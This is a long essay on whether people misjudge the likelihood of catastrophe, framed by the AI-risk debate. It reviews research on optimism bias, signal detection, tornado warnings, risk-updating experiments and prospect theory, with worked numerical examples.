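# Whether Human Judgment Errs Toward Optimism or Pessimism About Catastrophe

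## What counts as an optimistic or a pessimistic error

People err toward optimism when they judge a disaster less likely than the evidence warrants, and toward pessimism when they judge it more likely. Psychologists have reported both errors. One large literature describes an *optimism bias*, a systematic tendency to judge bad outcomes less likely, or good ones more likely, than the evidence warrants. Another describes a *negativity bias*, the tendency of bad events and bad news to affect attention, memory and evaluation more than good ones do. History has examples of both errors, including famines that experts predicted but that never came and dangers that officials dismissed before they arrived.

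In the debate over whether artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, writers accuse the public both of failing to see danger and of being too ready to expect disaster. It is hard to see how both charges can be true of the same public. The first would mean that people's calm is no reassurance, and the second that their alarm is no evidence of danger.

The addiction charge appears in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), an essay that discusses nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming before AI. It concludes that the demand for "techno-apocalypses" is much greater than the supply. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, treats the panic over AI as just the latest in a series that all proved wrong. AEI's *How ‘Negativity Bias’ Skews the Conversation About Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from another think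 tank, explains the bias by arguing that anxious ancestors outlived relaxed ones, so their descendants look for problems whether or not there are any. The same post concedes that the investor Marc Andreessen, who had just published a long attack on AI "doomers", could be accused of the opposite error.

On the other side, the campaign group PauseAI holds that people who expect themselves and their children to grow old will accept almost any explanation of a scientist's warning except that the scientist believes it. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, drafted an overview of the biases he expected to impair assessments of AI risk. In *Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk*, he says that a prospective co-author had the overview cut from a research agenda because the co-author feared that AI academics knew too little cognitive science. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially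 affecting judgement of global risks*, suggested that human extinction is so unlike ordinary death tolls that it triggers a "different mode of thinking", in which people who would never hurt a child say that perhaps the species does not deserve to survive.

Much of this quarrel is about different things under one name.

### A wrong probability, and what people mistake for it

A probability judgment is in error when it doesn't match either the evidence the person had or the way things turned out. These two standards can give different results. A surgeon who relies on good records to give a patient a 10% chance of a complication has not made a mistake if the complication occurs. A single outcome rarely shows that a forecaster was wrong, but a long run of outcomes can. The test is *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated forecaster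 gives each of many disasters a 10% chance, about one in ten will happen. The forecaster has been too optimistic if three in ten happen, and too pessimistic if only one in a hundred does. There is no such run of cases for human extinction, so forecasts of it can be judged only against the evidence, and the parties to the AI debate disagree about what the evidence supports.

A belief's accuracy is separate from its benefit to the person who holds it. *Rational Optimism*, a philosophical article, relies on the usual distinction between epistemic rationality (believing what one's evidence strongly supports) and instrumental rationality (serving one's goals). A patient who overrates her chance of recovery is wrong about it even if her optimism helps her sleep better and heal faster.

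Fear is easily confused with a probability. Wiggins (2026), in *Why Doesn't the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, imagines a new kind of nuclear power, cheap and abundant, with a 10% chance of killing everyone at some point in the next fifty years. He thinks most people would hold off. Yet he reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and that such statements get nothing like the expected reaction in public debate. Wiggins explains this by the *affect heuristic*, the habit of gauging a risk by the emotion it provokes, and he declines to say whether the estimates are reasonable. That restraint seems right, because a person may believe the 10% and feel nothing, or lie awake over a one-in-a-million risk, and we can't learn the right number from either reaction.

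Behaviour also does not reveal a forecast in any simple way. A family can insure its house without predicting a fire. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Modern Worries* that fears grow relative to hopes as people consider longer periods and larger parts of society, because a bad outcome often needs only one thing to go wrong. He considers AI close to a peak example because most published words about it are fears, though he grants that investments in it reveal great hopes. A society can therefore look pessimistic judged by its essays and optimistic judged by its investments, but neither measure is a probability estimate.

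Severity also needs to be recorded separately from likelihood. As *Unrealistic Optimism and Risk for COVID-19 Disease* explains, research on health behaviour treats the perceived likelihood of a harm and its perceived severity as distinct factors in whether people protect themselves. Someone may estimate the chance of a pandemic correctly but underestimate its severity, expecting an illness no worse than a bad cold. Similarly, two people who both put the chance of "catastrophe" at 10% may have different events in mind, such as a financial crash and human extinction.

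A warning that comes ten years early has the date wrong, but it may still have had the probability right. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) discusses "AI 2027", a forecast co-written by the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander. Pinker reports that Alexander has put the probability of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three. He adds that 2027, then six weeks away, was the forecasters' "modal" year, and that their medians were "somewhat longer". The *mode* is the single most likely year, and the *median* is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event as likely as not to have happened. If a forecast is spread over several decades, the most likely year may hold only a tenth of the total probability, so the forecaster mostly expects that year to pass without the event. The scenario itself puts the killing in mid-2030, so 2027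 can only be the date of some earlier step. An uneventful 2027 would therefore do little to show whether the probability of extinction was wrong.

### Four comparisons

Studies of optimism and pessimism identify errors by comparing people's judgments with a standard. They use four such standards, some of which are more informative about catastrophe than others.

The best-known evidence for optimism comes from studies that ask people to compare themselves with others. People rate a misfortune as less likely to happen to them than to the average person, which psychologists call *comparative optimism*. Researchers dispute whether this is a real bias. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (Harris, de Molière and colleagues, 2017) found no sign of it in five studies after controlling for statistical artefacts. Even if the bias is real, it doesn't show that people underestimate their risk, because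 a man can rate his own risk of a heart attack below his neighbour's and still overestimate both. The method also can't measure optimism about a disaster that would kill everyone, because each person's risk would be the same.

In other surveys, people judge whether crime, poverty or the world in general has got worse. Good records, where they exist, can show that people are wrong about the direction of a trend. But these trends describe average conditions, and the chance of a rare disaster can move in the opposite direction. Child mortality fell over the decades when the United States and the Soviet Union built nuclear arsenals able to kill hundreds of millions of people. Someone who wrongly believed that children's health was declining might still have been right to worry about nuclear war.

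A stricter method compares people's estimates of a risk with its known frequency. The psychological study *Warmth and competence predict overoptimistic beliefs for out-group but not in-group members* calls the error this can reveal absolute optimism, and gives the example of a person who overestimates the odds of winning a lottery. The method measures the size of an error as well as its direction, and can help identify its cause. Yudkowsky cites 1979 work by Combs and Slovic, who counted the deaths that two newspapers reported and found that people's errors about causes of death correlated strongly (0.85 and 0.89) with the papers' selective coverage. The method can't be used for an event that has never happened, because there is no known frequency to compare with. Applying findings about risks such as strokes and car crashes to such an event requires a guess about how people think outside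 the tested range.

The remaining comparison, between forecasts and outcomes, addresses the question most directly but is the hardest to carry out. It requires many forecasts written down in advance, each with a date and preferably a number, and there are few catastrophes to compare them with. When people act on a warning and the threat recedes, the result is an *averted catastrophe*, which looks the same as a false alarm in a bare list of events. Nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of extinction.

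Most historical warnings came without a probability, so we know only whether someone raised an alarm. To judge such a record, we need a way to distinguish poor recognition of danger from a readiness to raise the alarm.

### Two judges

*Signal detection theory* was built to classify such errors. Psychologists first used it to study perception, such as how listeners decide whether a faint tone has sounded, and have since applied it to juries, medical diagnosis and factory inspection. In the theory, each case presents the judge with some amount of evidence. Real threats tend to present more evidence than harmless cases, but the two groups overlap. The judge picks an *alarm threshold*, the amount of evidence above which to raise the alarm. A real threat above the threshold is a hit, and one below it is a *miss*. A harmless case above the threshold is a *false alarm*, which for catastrophe means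 a warning of something that was not going to happen even if nobody had acted.

A judge who lowers the threshold catches more real threats but also raises more false alarms. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) point out in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that the only way to get both more hits and fewer false alarms is to reduce the overlap between real threats and harmless ones. A judge's *sensitivity* is how far apart the two groups lie for that judge, which determines how well the judge can tell them apart, regardless of readiness to raise an alarm. They give the example of radiologists, who in the 1940s were disturbed to find that colleagues classified the same X-ray differently. Part of the reason was that some doctors needed less evidence than others to call an image abnormal.

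Suppose judges A and B both look at the same 1,000 suspected threats, of which 50 are real. The *base rate* is therefore 5%.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats flagged, of 50 | 45 | 25 |
| Real threats missed | 5 | 25 |
| Harmless cases flagged, of 950 | 190 | 19 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 81% | 43% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 2.12 | 2.05 |
| Threshold (*c*) | −0.22 | +1.03 |

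A flags harmless cases ten times as often as B, but the two are almost equally good at telling real threats from harmless cases. This ability, called sensitivity, depends on the share of real threats that the judge flags (*H*) and the share of harmless cases that the judge flags (*F*). The formula is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *z* turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For A, *H* is 0.90 and *F* is 0.20, which gives 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12. For B, *H* is 0.50 and *F* is 0.02, which gives 0 + 2.05 = 2.05. They differ mainly in their threshold, *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], where a negative value means the judge leans toward flagging a case. Which threshold is better depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

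(The near-equality rests on an assumption. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that *d′* is a pure measure of sensitivity only if the evidence follows a bell curve in both groups, with the same spread, and that yes-or-no answers alone cannot show whether it does.)

Simple accuracy would mislead here, because a judge who never raised an alarm would be right in 950 of the 1,000 cases, compared with 956 for B and 805 for A.

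The example also shows why an alarm is not a probability. A *prior* is the probability one assigns to a claim before weighing its specific evidence. With nothing else to go on, a sensible prior here is the base rate of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. An alarm from A is 4.5 times as likely for a real threat as for a harmless one (0.90 against 0.20), so it moves the odds to 4.5 to 19, a probability of about 19%. An alarm from B is 25 times as likely for a real threat and moves the probability to about 57%. Someone who treated each alarm as a prediction would call A very pessimistic, because about four out of five of A's alarms are false. But if A gives the probability as "roughly one in five" with each alarm, A is well calibrated.

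The share of alarms that are false rises when real threats are rarer. Suppose only 5 of the 1,000 threats are real, and both judges keep the same thresholds and the same ability to tell real threats from false ones. About 98% of A's alarms are then false, and about 89% of B's. We should expect a high share of false alarms from anyone who watches for very rare events, so it does not show poor discrimination.

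In the AEI post's evolutionary story, anxious ancestors survived because a needless scare did them less harm than a lion attack. If this is right, natural selection lowered their threshold for alarm, but that does not imply that they, or we, state probabilities that are too high.

Tornado warnings in the United States are a real case of the same kind. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, examined 31 years of warnings. From about 2008 to 2011, roughly three warnings in four were false, and forecasters warned in advance of about two thirds of tornadoes. From 2012 the share of false warnings fell, but the share of tornadoes that got an advance warning also fell, to about half by 2013–2016. Estimated sensitivity hardly changed, so forecasters had apparently begun to demand more evidence before issuing a warning. Brooks and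 Correia connect this shift with calls for fewer false alarms after the tornadoes of spring 2011, above all the one that struck Joplin, Missouri. According to the Commerce Department inspector general's *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service* (2025), the service met its target for false alarms in nine of twelve years but consistently missed its targets for detection and lead time. Whether forecasters appeared to be improving or getting worse would therefore have depended on whether an auditor looked only at false alarms or only at misses.

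Even this record is incomplete. Glahn (2005) observed that nobody knows how many harmless storms the forecasters considered and correctly decided not to warn about. Brooks and Correia had to assume that one in ten of the cases under consideration was a tornado. They call the figure arbitrary and say that it affects the quantities but not the direction of the result. The gap is much larger for warnings of catastrophe, because nobody has kept a list of the worries that experts examined and dropped. A critic who collects failed prophecies can count false alarms, and a campaigner who collects ignored warnings can count misses, but neither has enough information to work out how well anyone was judging.

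## Do people underestimate their own risks?

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called optimism "the most significant of the cognitive biases", and most of the research behind that view is based on people's answers to questions about their own lives. In the late 1970s Neil Weinstein, also a psychologist, had 258 college students compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates' chances. Some events were good, such as owning a home or living past eighty, and others were bad, such as lung cancer or a heart attack before forty. Weinstein reported in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980) that, on average, the students thought they were more likely than their classmates to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones.

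Any one student could have been right to claim a below-average risk. A non-smoker, for example, does have a lower than average risk of lung cancer. But if everybody answers accurately, those below the average should balance those above it, and the mean answer should be "the same as average". If the mean differed from that, Weinstein could conclude that the group was wrong without knowing which students were.

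Researchers later found the same pattern for car accidents, crime, natural disasters and unwanted pregnancies, usually using a scale from −3 (much less likely than the average person) to +3 (much more likely). Those who studied crime called it an illusion of unique invulnerability, because people who had never been victims saw themselves as less vulnerable than most others. They worried that such people would not take precautions. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. Dillard and colleagues found in 2009 that students who were unrealistically optimistic about avoiding a drinking problem had more hangovers and missed more classes a month later. But Taylor and colleagues found in 1992 that HIV-positive gay men who were unrealistically optimistic about not developing AIDS took better care of their health.

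### How accurate people can look optimistic

The averaging argument is sound in principle, but the questionnaires don't meet its conditions. *Unrealistic optimism about future life events: a cautionary note* (Harris and Hahn, 2011) identified three ways unbiased people could produce Weinstein's result.

One is the limited response scale. Suppose 100 people have perfect foresight, and exactly one of them will get a certain disease. The average risk is 1%. The 99 who know they will stay well answer −1, a little below average, and the one who will fall ill answers +3, the highest number available. The mean is

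(99 × −1 + 1 × 3) / 100 = −0.96,

which looks like optimism though nobody is wrong. For the answers to cancel out, the unlucky person would have to answer +99. The rarer the misfortune, the worse this gets, and researchers have mostly asked about rare misfortunes. For lung cancer, which about 6% of people in Britain get, Harris and colleagues calculate a mean of −0.76 on the same assumptions. They also cite an experiment by Otten and van der Pligt in which people appeared more optimistic on a scale from −4 to +4 than on one from −100 to +100.

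Even with a longer scale, sampling can make a group look optimistic. Suppose people can answer with any number, so that someone who will fall ill can say +99, and a study draws 100 people at random from a large population in which 1% will get the disease. The sample has a 37% chance of including no future patients, a 37% chance of including exactly one, and a 26% chance of including more. If it includes none, everyone answers −1 and the group looks optimistic. The errors would average out over a great many studies, but more individual studies would lean toward optimism than toward pessimism.

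The remaining artefact, base rate regression, arises because people don't know exactly how common an event is. Random errors about a rare event push estimates up toward the middle of the scale, since there is little room to err downward. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people will get a disease, but they all believe the number is 200. Each takes a test that flags 80% of those who will get it and 20% of those who won't, so it flags 40 + 190 = 230 people. Anyone who correctly combines their result with the mistaken 20% base rate will estimate their own risk at 50% if flagged and about 6% if not. On average, people therefore put their own risk at 16% and the average person's at 20%, which a psychologist would record as comparative optimism. Yet their average risk is actually 5%, so they have overestimated it about threefold.

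Adam Harris summed up the objection in a blog post, *Questioning Optimism*: "Unbiased agents appear biased!" He also proposed a simple check. The artefacts depend on how rare an event is, not on whether people want it. If they explain the data, people should also rate themselves less likely than average to experience rare good events, which would count as pessimism. If wishful thinking explains the data, people should rate themselves more likely than average to experience those events.

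Harris and colleagues ran that check on 102 women at Cardiff University, using 40 events mostly taken or adapted from Weinstein's list but with more of the rare good ones. On a scale from −5 to +5, the students gave a mean of −0.32 for bad events, the familiar result. For good events the mean was −0.46. They thought themselves more likely than their peers to start on a salary above £20,000 (+0.40), less likely to start above £30,000 (−0.84), and less likely still to start above £40,000 (−1.38). If desire were driving the answers, it is odd that the larger salaries did worse. How common the students thought an event was accounted for 58% of the variation between events, and how much they wanted it added nothing. (An earlier study by Chambers, Windschitl and Suls had found that desirability still mattered after a similar adjustment, but it used one group's ratings of the events to explain another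 group's answers.)

In its other four experiments, the team supplied the probability instead of asking about real-life events, because nobody can know what private information a person brings to a question about heart attacks. In one, 96 students looked at a grid of black and white squares that stood for hospital beds, the black ones infected with an often fatal virus. Half estimated the chance that they themselves would get an infected bed, and half the chance that a student called Sarah would. The estimates for oneself were, if anything, slightly higher. In another, the experimenters offered or described a game to 200 people in London. The player would draw a counter from a bag of six, four times, replacing it each time, and lose £5 if the single red one ever came out. People's estimates did not depend on whether they or someone else would be playing, but the average was 46% when the red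 counter cost somebody £5 and 37% when it cost nothing. Both averages were below the true chance of about 52%, but the prospect of a loss raised the estimate. Harris and colleagues call this a *severity effect*, and it is the opposite of optimism.

When they repeated the game with 240 people and worked harder to convince the players that the £5 was really theirs, the severity effect disappeared. Players who stood to lose gave higher estimates of their own risk than other players gave of someone else's. None of the experiments found optimism, but their results are too inconsistent to establish general pessimism.

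These experiments count against the idea that wanting to avoid an outcome is enough to make people think it less likely, but they are weaker evidence against other explanations of optimism. *Age Group Differences in Household Accident Risk Perceptions* reports that a review by Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd found less comparative optimism about events outside personal control. People have little or no control over beds assigned at random or counters drawn from a bag, so someone who thinks that drivers overrate their skill, or that smokers overrate their willpower, would not expect to find much optimism there. The experiments also gave people all the relevant information, whereas in ordinary life people choose what to read and whom to ask, and may choose badly, as Harris and colleagues acknowledge.

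James Shepperd and colleagues, Weinstein among them, had already replied to Harris and Hahn in *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism* (2013). They argued that researchers had used one name for several findings, since optimism can be comparative or absolute and can be measured in an individual or a group. They said the artefacts mainly affect group-level comparisons with others, and even there are "not nearly as problematic as they might seem". Harris and colleagues accept the distinction but point out that most of the research is of the kind the artefacts affect. That seems a fair reply, because even a large number of studies showing comparative optimism is weak evidence of bias if accurate people could have given the same answers.

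### Why rarity can look like desire

Some years before the statistical critique, Kruger and Burrus had offered a psychological explanation in *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)* that also did not rely on wishful thinking. When people compare their chances with the average person's, they think about their own and neglect the average person's. A student asked whether she is more likely than average to own a home answers "more likely" because she thinks she probably will own one, forgetting that the average person probably will too. Asked about lung cancer, she answers "less likely" because she thinks she probably won't get it.

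Weinstein's good events tended to be common and his bad ones rare, so this habit alone would make his students look optimistic. His own data were consistent with this, since the best predictor of how favourably students compared themselves on a good event was how probable other students had judged it to be. Kruger and Burrus separated rarity from desirability by asking 50 University of Illinois students about 28 events, many of them in matched pairs. The table gives some of the results on a scale from −3 to +3, where zero means "average".

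| Common version | Mean | Rare version | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning a car | +1.24 | Owning an airplane | −1.26 |
| Living past 70 | +0.80 | Living past 100 | −0.16 |
| Ticket for driving too fast | +0.70 | Ticket for driving too slow | −1.20 |
| Heart broken before 40 | +0.58 | Heart attack before 40 | −0.70 |

Students thought themselves more likely than average to experience common events and less likely to experience rare ones, whether or not they wanted them to happen. Desirability had a much weaker effect, and in a repeat with 101 students it had no overall effect on these direct comparisons. The repeat also asked students to compare themselves with the median student, someone more at risk than half the student body and less at risk than the other half. This matters because most people can be below the mean when a few are far above it, but no more than half can be below the median.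 The pattern held for 35 of 36 events, so the skew that produced −0.96 among the people with perfect foresight probably doesn't fully explain it.

Kruger and Burrus also found that the students' comparisons followed their estimates of their own chances much more closely than their estimates of other people's. Harris and colleagues object that this is weak evidence that the students neglected other people's chances, because someone who divides her own risk by the average risk, giving both their proper weight, can produce the same pattern of correlations. A reversed question gave more persuasive evidence. When students had to say how likely the median student was compared with themselves, their answers depended more on the median student's chances than on their own. Part of the apparent self-centredness therefore depends on which person the question puts first.

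Other results from Kruger and Burrus favour the older view. When they had the students estimate their own chances and the other person's separately, and calculated the difference themselves, the usual optimism returned. In the repeat study, students rated their chances of common good events an average of 8 percentage points higher than the median student's, and their chances of rare bad events 4 points lower. Even for common bad events, where direct comparisons had shown pessimism, they rated their own chances about one point lower. *Perceived event frequency and the optimistic bias* similarly reports that as an event seems more frequent, the bias can grow or shrink, depending on whether people compare themselves with a peer or rate the two separately. Base rate regression could produce some of the gap in separate estimates of bad events, but it can't easily explain why students also rated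 their chances of rare good events higher. So there may well be some wishful thinking, but a few percentage points is modest compared with the claim that people think themselves invulnerable.

### Good news and bad news

Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011), in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, studied how people revised estimates of their own risks, a method that did not depend on comparing oneself with others. According to Scientific American's *Neural Responses Reveal Our Optimistic Bent*, the participants were 19 people aged 19 to 27. They estimated their chance of suffering each of 80 unpleasant events, which ranged from missing a flight to a cancer diagnosis, according to Science News' *A mind for optimism*. After each estimate, the experimenters showed them the event's actual frequency among similar people, and later asked for a new estimate.

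Learning that the average risk of burglary is 30% is good news for someone who had estimated their own risk at 40% and bad news for someone who had guessed 10%. The *update* is how far the person then moves their estimate toward the average. Participants updated more after good news than after bad, and 15 of the 19 (79%) showed this asymmetry.

The better figures for the size of optimistic update bias, the tendency to revise beliefs more after good news than after bad, come from a larger sample. In *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, Garrett and Sharot (2017) tested 142 people online with everyday events that might happen in the next month, such as an argument with a relative. For unpleasant events, people revised their estimates by an average of 10.7 percentage points after good news and 6.6 after bad. For pleasant events, where good news means learning that the event is more common than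 one thought, the figures were 8.7 and 7.8. The researchers excluded 56 of the original 200 participants because their scores on a questionnaire suggested possible depression, so the sample represents a narrower group than the general public.

An asymmetry like this pushes beliefs in an optimistic direction, but whether people's final estimates are too high or too low depends on where they started and whether they have good reason to differ from the average. Someone who starts at 50%, hears that the average is 30% and lowers their estimate by 10.7 points is still above the average.

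The critique centred on that second condition. Shah, Harris and others argued in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* (2016) that the experiments had misclassified some of the news. In *What is unrealistic optimism?* (2017), Jefferson, Bortolotti and Kuzmanovic give the example of John, who thinks that 25% of people have heart attacks and that his own risk is 35% because of his family history. He then learns that the true average is 30%. The experimenters score this as good news because 30% is lower than his estimate of his own risk, but it is bad news for John because heart attacks are more common than he thought. If his family history multiplies the odds as much as before, he should raise his own risk to about 41%, and the experimenters will record him as rejecting good news.

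The same mistake can create false optimism. Suppose someone thinks the average risk of robbery is 40%, has good reason to put her own at 10%, and learns that the average is 30%. The experiment counts this as bad news because 30 is more than 10. But the average is lower than she thought, so she should lower her own estimate to about 7%, and the experiment will then record her as moving the wrong way after bad news. If most participants think they are safer than average, cases like hers will outnumber cases like John's, and rational people will appear to discount bad news. Shah and colleagues simulated such a population and found the asymmetry.

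Garrett and Sharot replied that the simulation doesn't match real participants. They focused on the *likelihood ratio*, the factor by which personal information multiplies the average odds, which is below 1 for people who think themselves safer than average. Shah and colleagues had set it below 1 for 93% of their simulated people, with a mean of 0.70. The mean in Garrett and Sharot's earlier data was 1.12, not reliably different from 1. Garrett and Sharot, and another team, had also asked participants what they thought the average was, reclassified the news using those answers, and still found the asymmetry. This reply answers the misclassification charge well because it tests the charge against data, and few trials turned out to be misclassified.

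The dispute over pleasant events is harder to settle. The commentary *Toward a Neurobiology of Unrealistic Optimism* had called the bias robust but warned against studying it with unpleasant events alone. Shah and colleagues included pleasant events and found that people updated their estimates more after bad news about them, as would be expected if the bias were an artefact. Garrett and Sharot object that some of these events were near certainties, such as ever receiving a present, and that the researchers had made up the statistics. They also show that random numbers produce the same pattern when most of the listed events are rare, because the starting estimates lie further above the true figures than below them and so have more room to move down.

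This argument supports the 2017 experiment, whose events were evenly spread around 50%. But it also means that any updating study that uses mostly rare misfortunes will show optimism even in random data, unless the researchers equalise or adjust for the size of people's initial errors. Garrett and Sharot say that their group's earlier studies did so. Even in their own experiment, the asymmetry for pleasant events was less than one percentage point. There is decent evidence that people without depression revise their estimates of their personal risks too little after bad news, but weaker evidence that they do the same for pleasant events.

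### When everyone shares the danger

People can believe they will fare better than others even in a pandemic, which threatens the whole population. *Comparative Optimism, Self-Superiority, Egocentric Impact Perception and Health Information Seeking* surveyed more than 8,600 people about COVID-19. Respondents rated themselves 0.80 standard deviations less likely than others to catch it, and expected their illness to be 0.35 standard deviations less severe if they did. They also thought they had a fair amount of control over infection but little or none over severity, which partly explained why their optimism was stronger about infection. If comparative optimism requires some belief that one can protect oneself, people should show less of it about disasters they can't protect themselves from.

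These comparisons don't show whether people took the pandemic too lightly, and for a disaster that would kill everyone there would be nothing to compare. The updating experiments can come closer to an answer because they also work for estimates about a population. In *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk* (Garrett and Sharot, 2014), people revised their estimates of how common various risks were in general. They again revised more after good news, but their prior beliefs could explain the difference. The asymmetry held up only for risks to oneself. The researchers who have defended optimistic updating most firmly therefore do not claim to have shown it for risks to the public, and their work is not evidence that the public discounts warnings about a shared danger.

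One experiment by Harris and colleagues did ask about a shared danger. American participants all saw the same map of underground watercourses and estimated the chance that a container dropped at random would land close enough to contaminate one. Some read that the container held a poison that would kill thousands of people in their own city, some that it would kill thousands in a European city, and others that the water would only taste slightly different. The same people also played a dice game. Across the two tasks, estimates did not differ reliably according to whose home or money was at stake, but people gave higher probabilities when the outcome was worse.

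## How people and organisations judge rare disasters

Experiments suggest that people give too much weight to a rare disaster when they are told how likely it is, and too little when they judge by how often they have seen it happen. Someone may worry too much about a rare side effect she reads about in a leaflet, and too little about a flood that has never reached her street.

### Estimating causes of death

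In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) showed 106 pairs of causes of death to 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, and asked which cause in each pair was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year. They considered the League members some of the best-informed people in town. Participants usually chose correctly when one cause killed at least twice as many people as the other, but they made some large mistakes. Strokes killed almost twice as many people as all accidents combined, yet only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose stroke.

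The researchers then told 39 other students that 50,000 Americans died in motor vehicle accidents each year, and asked them to estimate the deaths from other causes. The table gives the geometric mean of their estimates for some of these causes, which limits the effect of a few extreme guesses.

| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
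| Lightning | 107 | 128 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |

The students overestimated causes that killed fewer than about 800 people a year and underestimated more common ones. Another group, told instead that electrocution killed 1,000 people a year, generally gave lower estimates and switched from overestimating to underestimating at around 250 deaths. The point at which people stop overestimating therefore depends partly on the number they have just heard.

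Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005) argued in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies* that much of the apparent exaggeration of rare dangers in the table could be *regression to the mean*. When two measures agree only roughly, extreme values on one tend to go with less extreme values on the other. Suppose three causes of death each kill 100 people a year, three each kill 1,000 and three each kill 10,000. People have a rough idea of how deadly each one is but make random mistakes.

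| | Judged 100 | Judged 1,000 | Judged 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly 100 | 2 causes | 1 cause | none |
| Truly 1,000 | 1 cause | 1 cause | 1 cause |
| Truly 10,000 | none | 1 cause | 2 causes |

People seem to overestimate rare dangers when the nine answers are grouped by actual deaths, but to underestimate them when the same answers are grouped by estimated deaths. The three causes in the top row are rare, killing 100 people each, but the estimates for them average 400. The three causes in the first column are those people think are rare, but they kill an average of 400 people each.

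When Hertwig and colleagues collected new estimates in Germany and grouped them by people's guesses instead of by the true figures, the bias reversed. The two patterns were not exactly symmetrical, so random error may not explain everything, though a reluctance to write down very large numbers might explain the rest. I would not rely on the 1978 results as evidence that people exaggerate rare dangers in general.

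Random error is a poor explanation for the gap between the students' estimates for tornadoes and lightning, however. The two killed similar numbers of people, but the students' estimate for tornadoes was more than five times as high. Lichtenstein and colleagues explained such differences by *availability*, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tornadoes are dramatic and newspapers report them, while deaths from asthma and diabetes get little attention. The researchers warned 30 students about this habit and asked them to correct for it, but these students did no better than others who were not warned.

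Availability isn't always misleading. Hertwig and colleagues asked people how many deaths from each cause they could recall among their family, friends and acquaintances. For the 1978 list of causes, these counts correlated at 0.87 with the true German figures, compared with 0.43 for mentions in the press. Recall also predicted the majority's wrong answer in 162 of the 199 comparisons that most people got wrong. Relying on the deaths one knows about is thus a reasonable method that sometimes fails, and it doesn't help people judge a disaster that has not killed anyone.

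### Giving a known probability too much weight

A person can know the right probability and still give it too much influence on a decision. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people choose between gambles. In this theory, people multiply the value of each outcome by a *decision weight* instead of its probability. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave a formula for the weight *w* of a probability *p*:

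*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / [*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ]^(1/γ)

Tversky and Kahneman (1992) estimated γ, the parameter in their probability-weighting formula, at about 0.69 for losses. With that value, the formula gives a 1% chance of a loss a weight of about 0.040, so people choose as if the chance were 4%. It gives a 90% chance a weight of about 0.77, so likely losses have less influence on choices than their probability warrants.

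A homeowner with a 1% chance of losing £100,000 has an expected loss of £1,000. If we ignore the theory's other adjustments, she would be willing to pay nearly £4,000 for insurance. She may still believe that the chance is exactly 1%, because the weights are inferred from people's choices rather than their stated beliefs.

The formula may be unreliable for very small probabilities. For a loss with a one-in-a-million chance, it gives a weight about 72 times the probability. But Kahneman and Tversky warned in 1979 that people either ignore highly unlikely events or give them too much weight, and a smooth curve can't represent both reactions.

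### Learning from a few draws

The experiments behind prospect theory told people the odds. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, by Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, compared telling people the odds with letting them learn from experience. The study used 100 students at the Technion in Israel. Half read descriptions of gambles. The others saw two buttons on a screen and could click them as often as they liked. Each click showed one possible result. When they felt ready, they chose one button to play for real money.

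One problem offered a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble's expected loss is slightly larger, at 3.2. Of those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had sampled outcomes. The formula fits the first group's choices because it weights a 10% chance of a loss at about 17%. The second group behaved as if the large loss were less likely than it was. Researchers call this difference between the groups the *description–experience gap*.

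Optimism does not easily explain this result, because the students who sampled also neglected rare good luck. Given a choice between a certain gain of 3 and a 10% chance of winning 32, 48% of those who read the odds gambled, compared with 20% of those who sampled. Wishful thinking should have made the chance of a large win more attractive.

A simpler explanation is that most people who sample a rare event see it less often than its true rate implies. The students made a median of 15 clicks, divided between the two buttons. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 1% chance of disaster, about 818 of them (0.99^20, or 82%) will never see one. About 165 will see one disaster, which is 5% of their draws, and the other 17 will see more. The group's average matches the true rate, because 20,000 draws should produce about 200 disasters, but those disasters all fall to the 18% of people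 who see them at five or more times the true rate. A person would need 69 draws to have an even chance of seeing at least one disaster.

In the problem with the rare loss of 32, all 12 students who had seen the loss less often than its probability implied took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Recent draws also mattered, and the last few are unlikely to include a rare event. Across all the problems, the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, and the first half predicted 59%.

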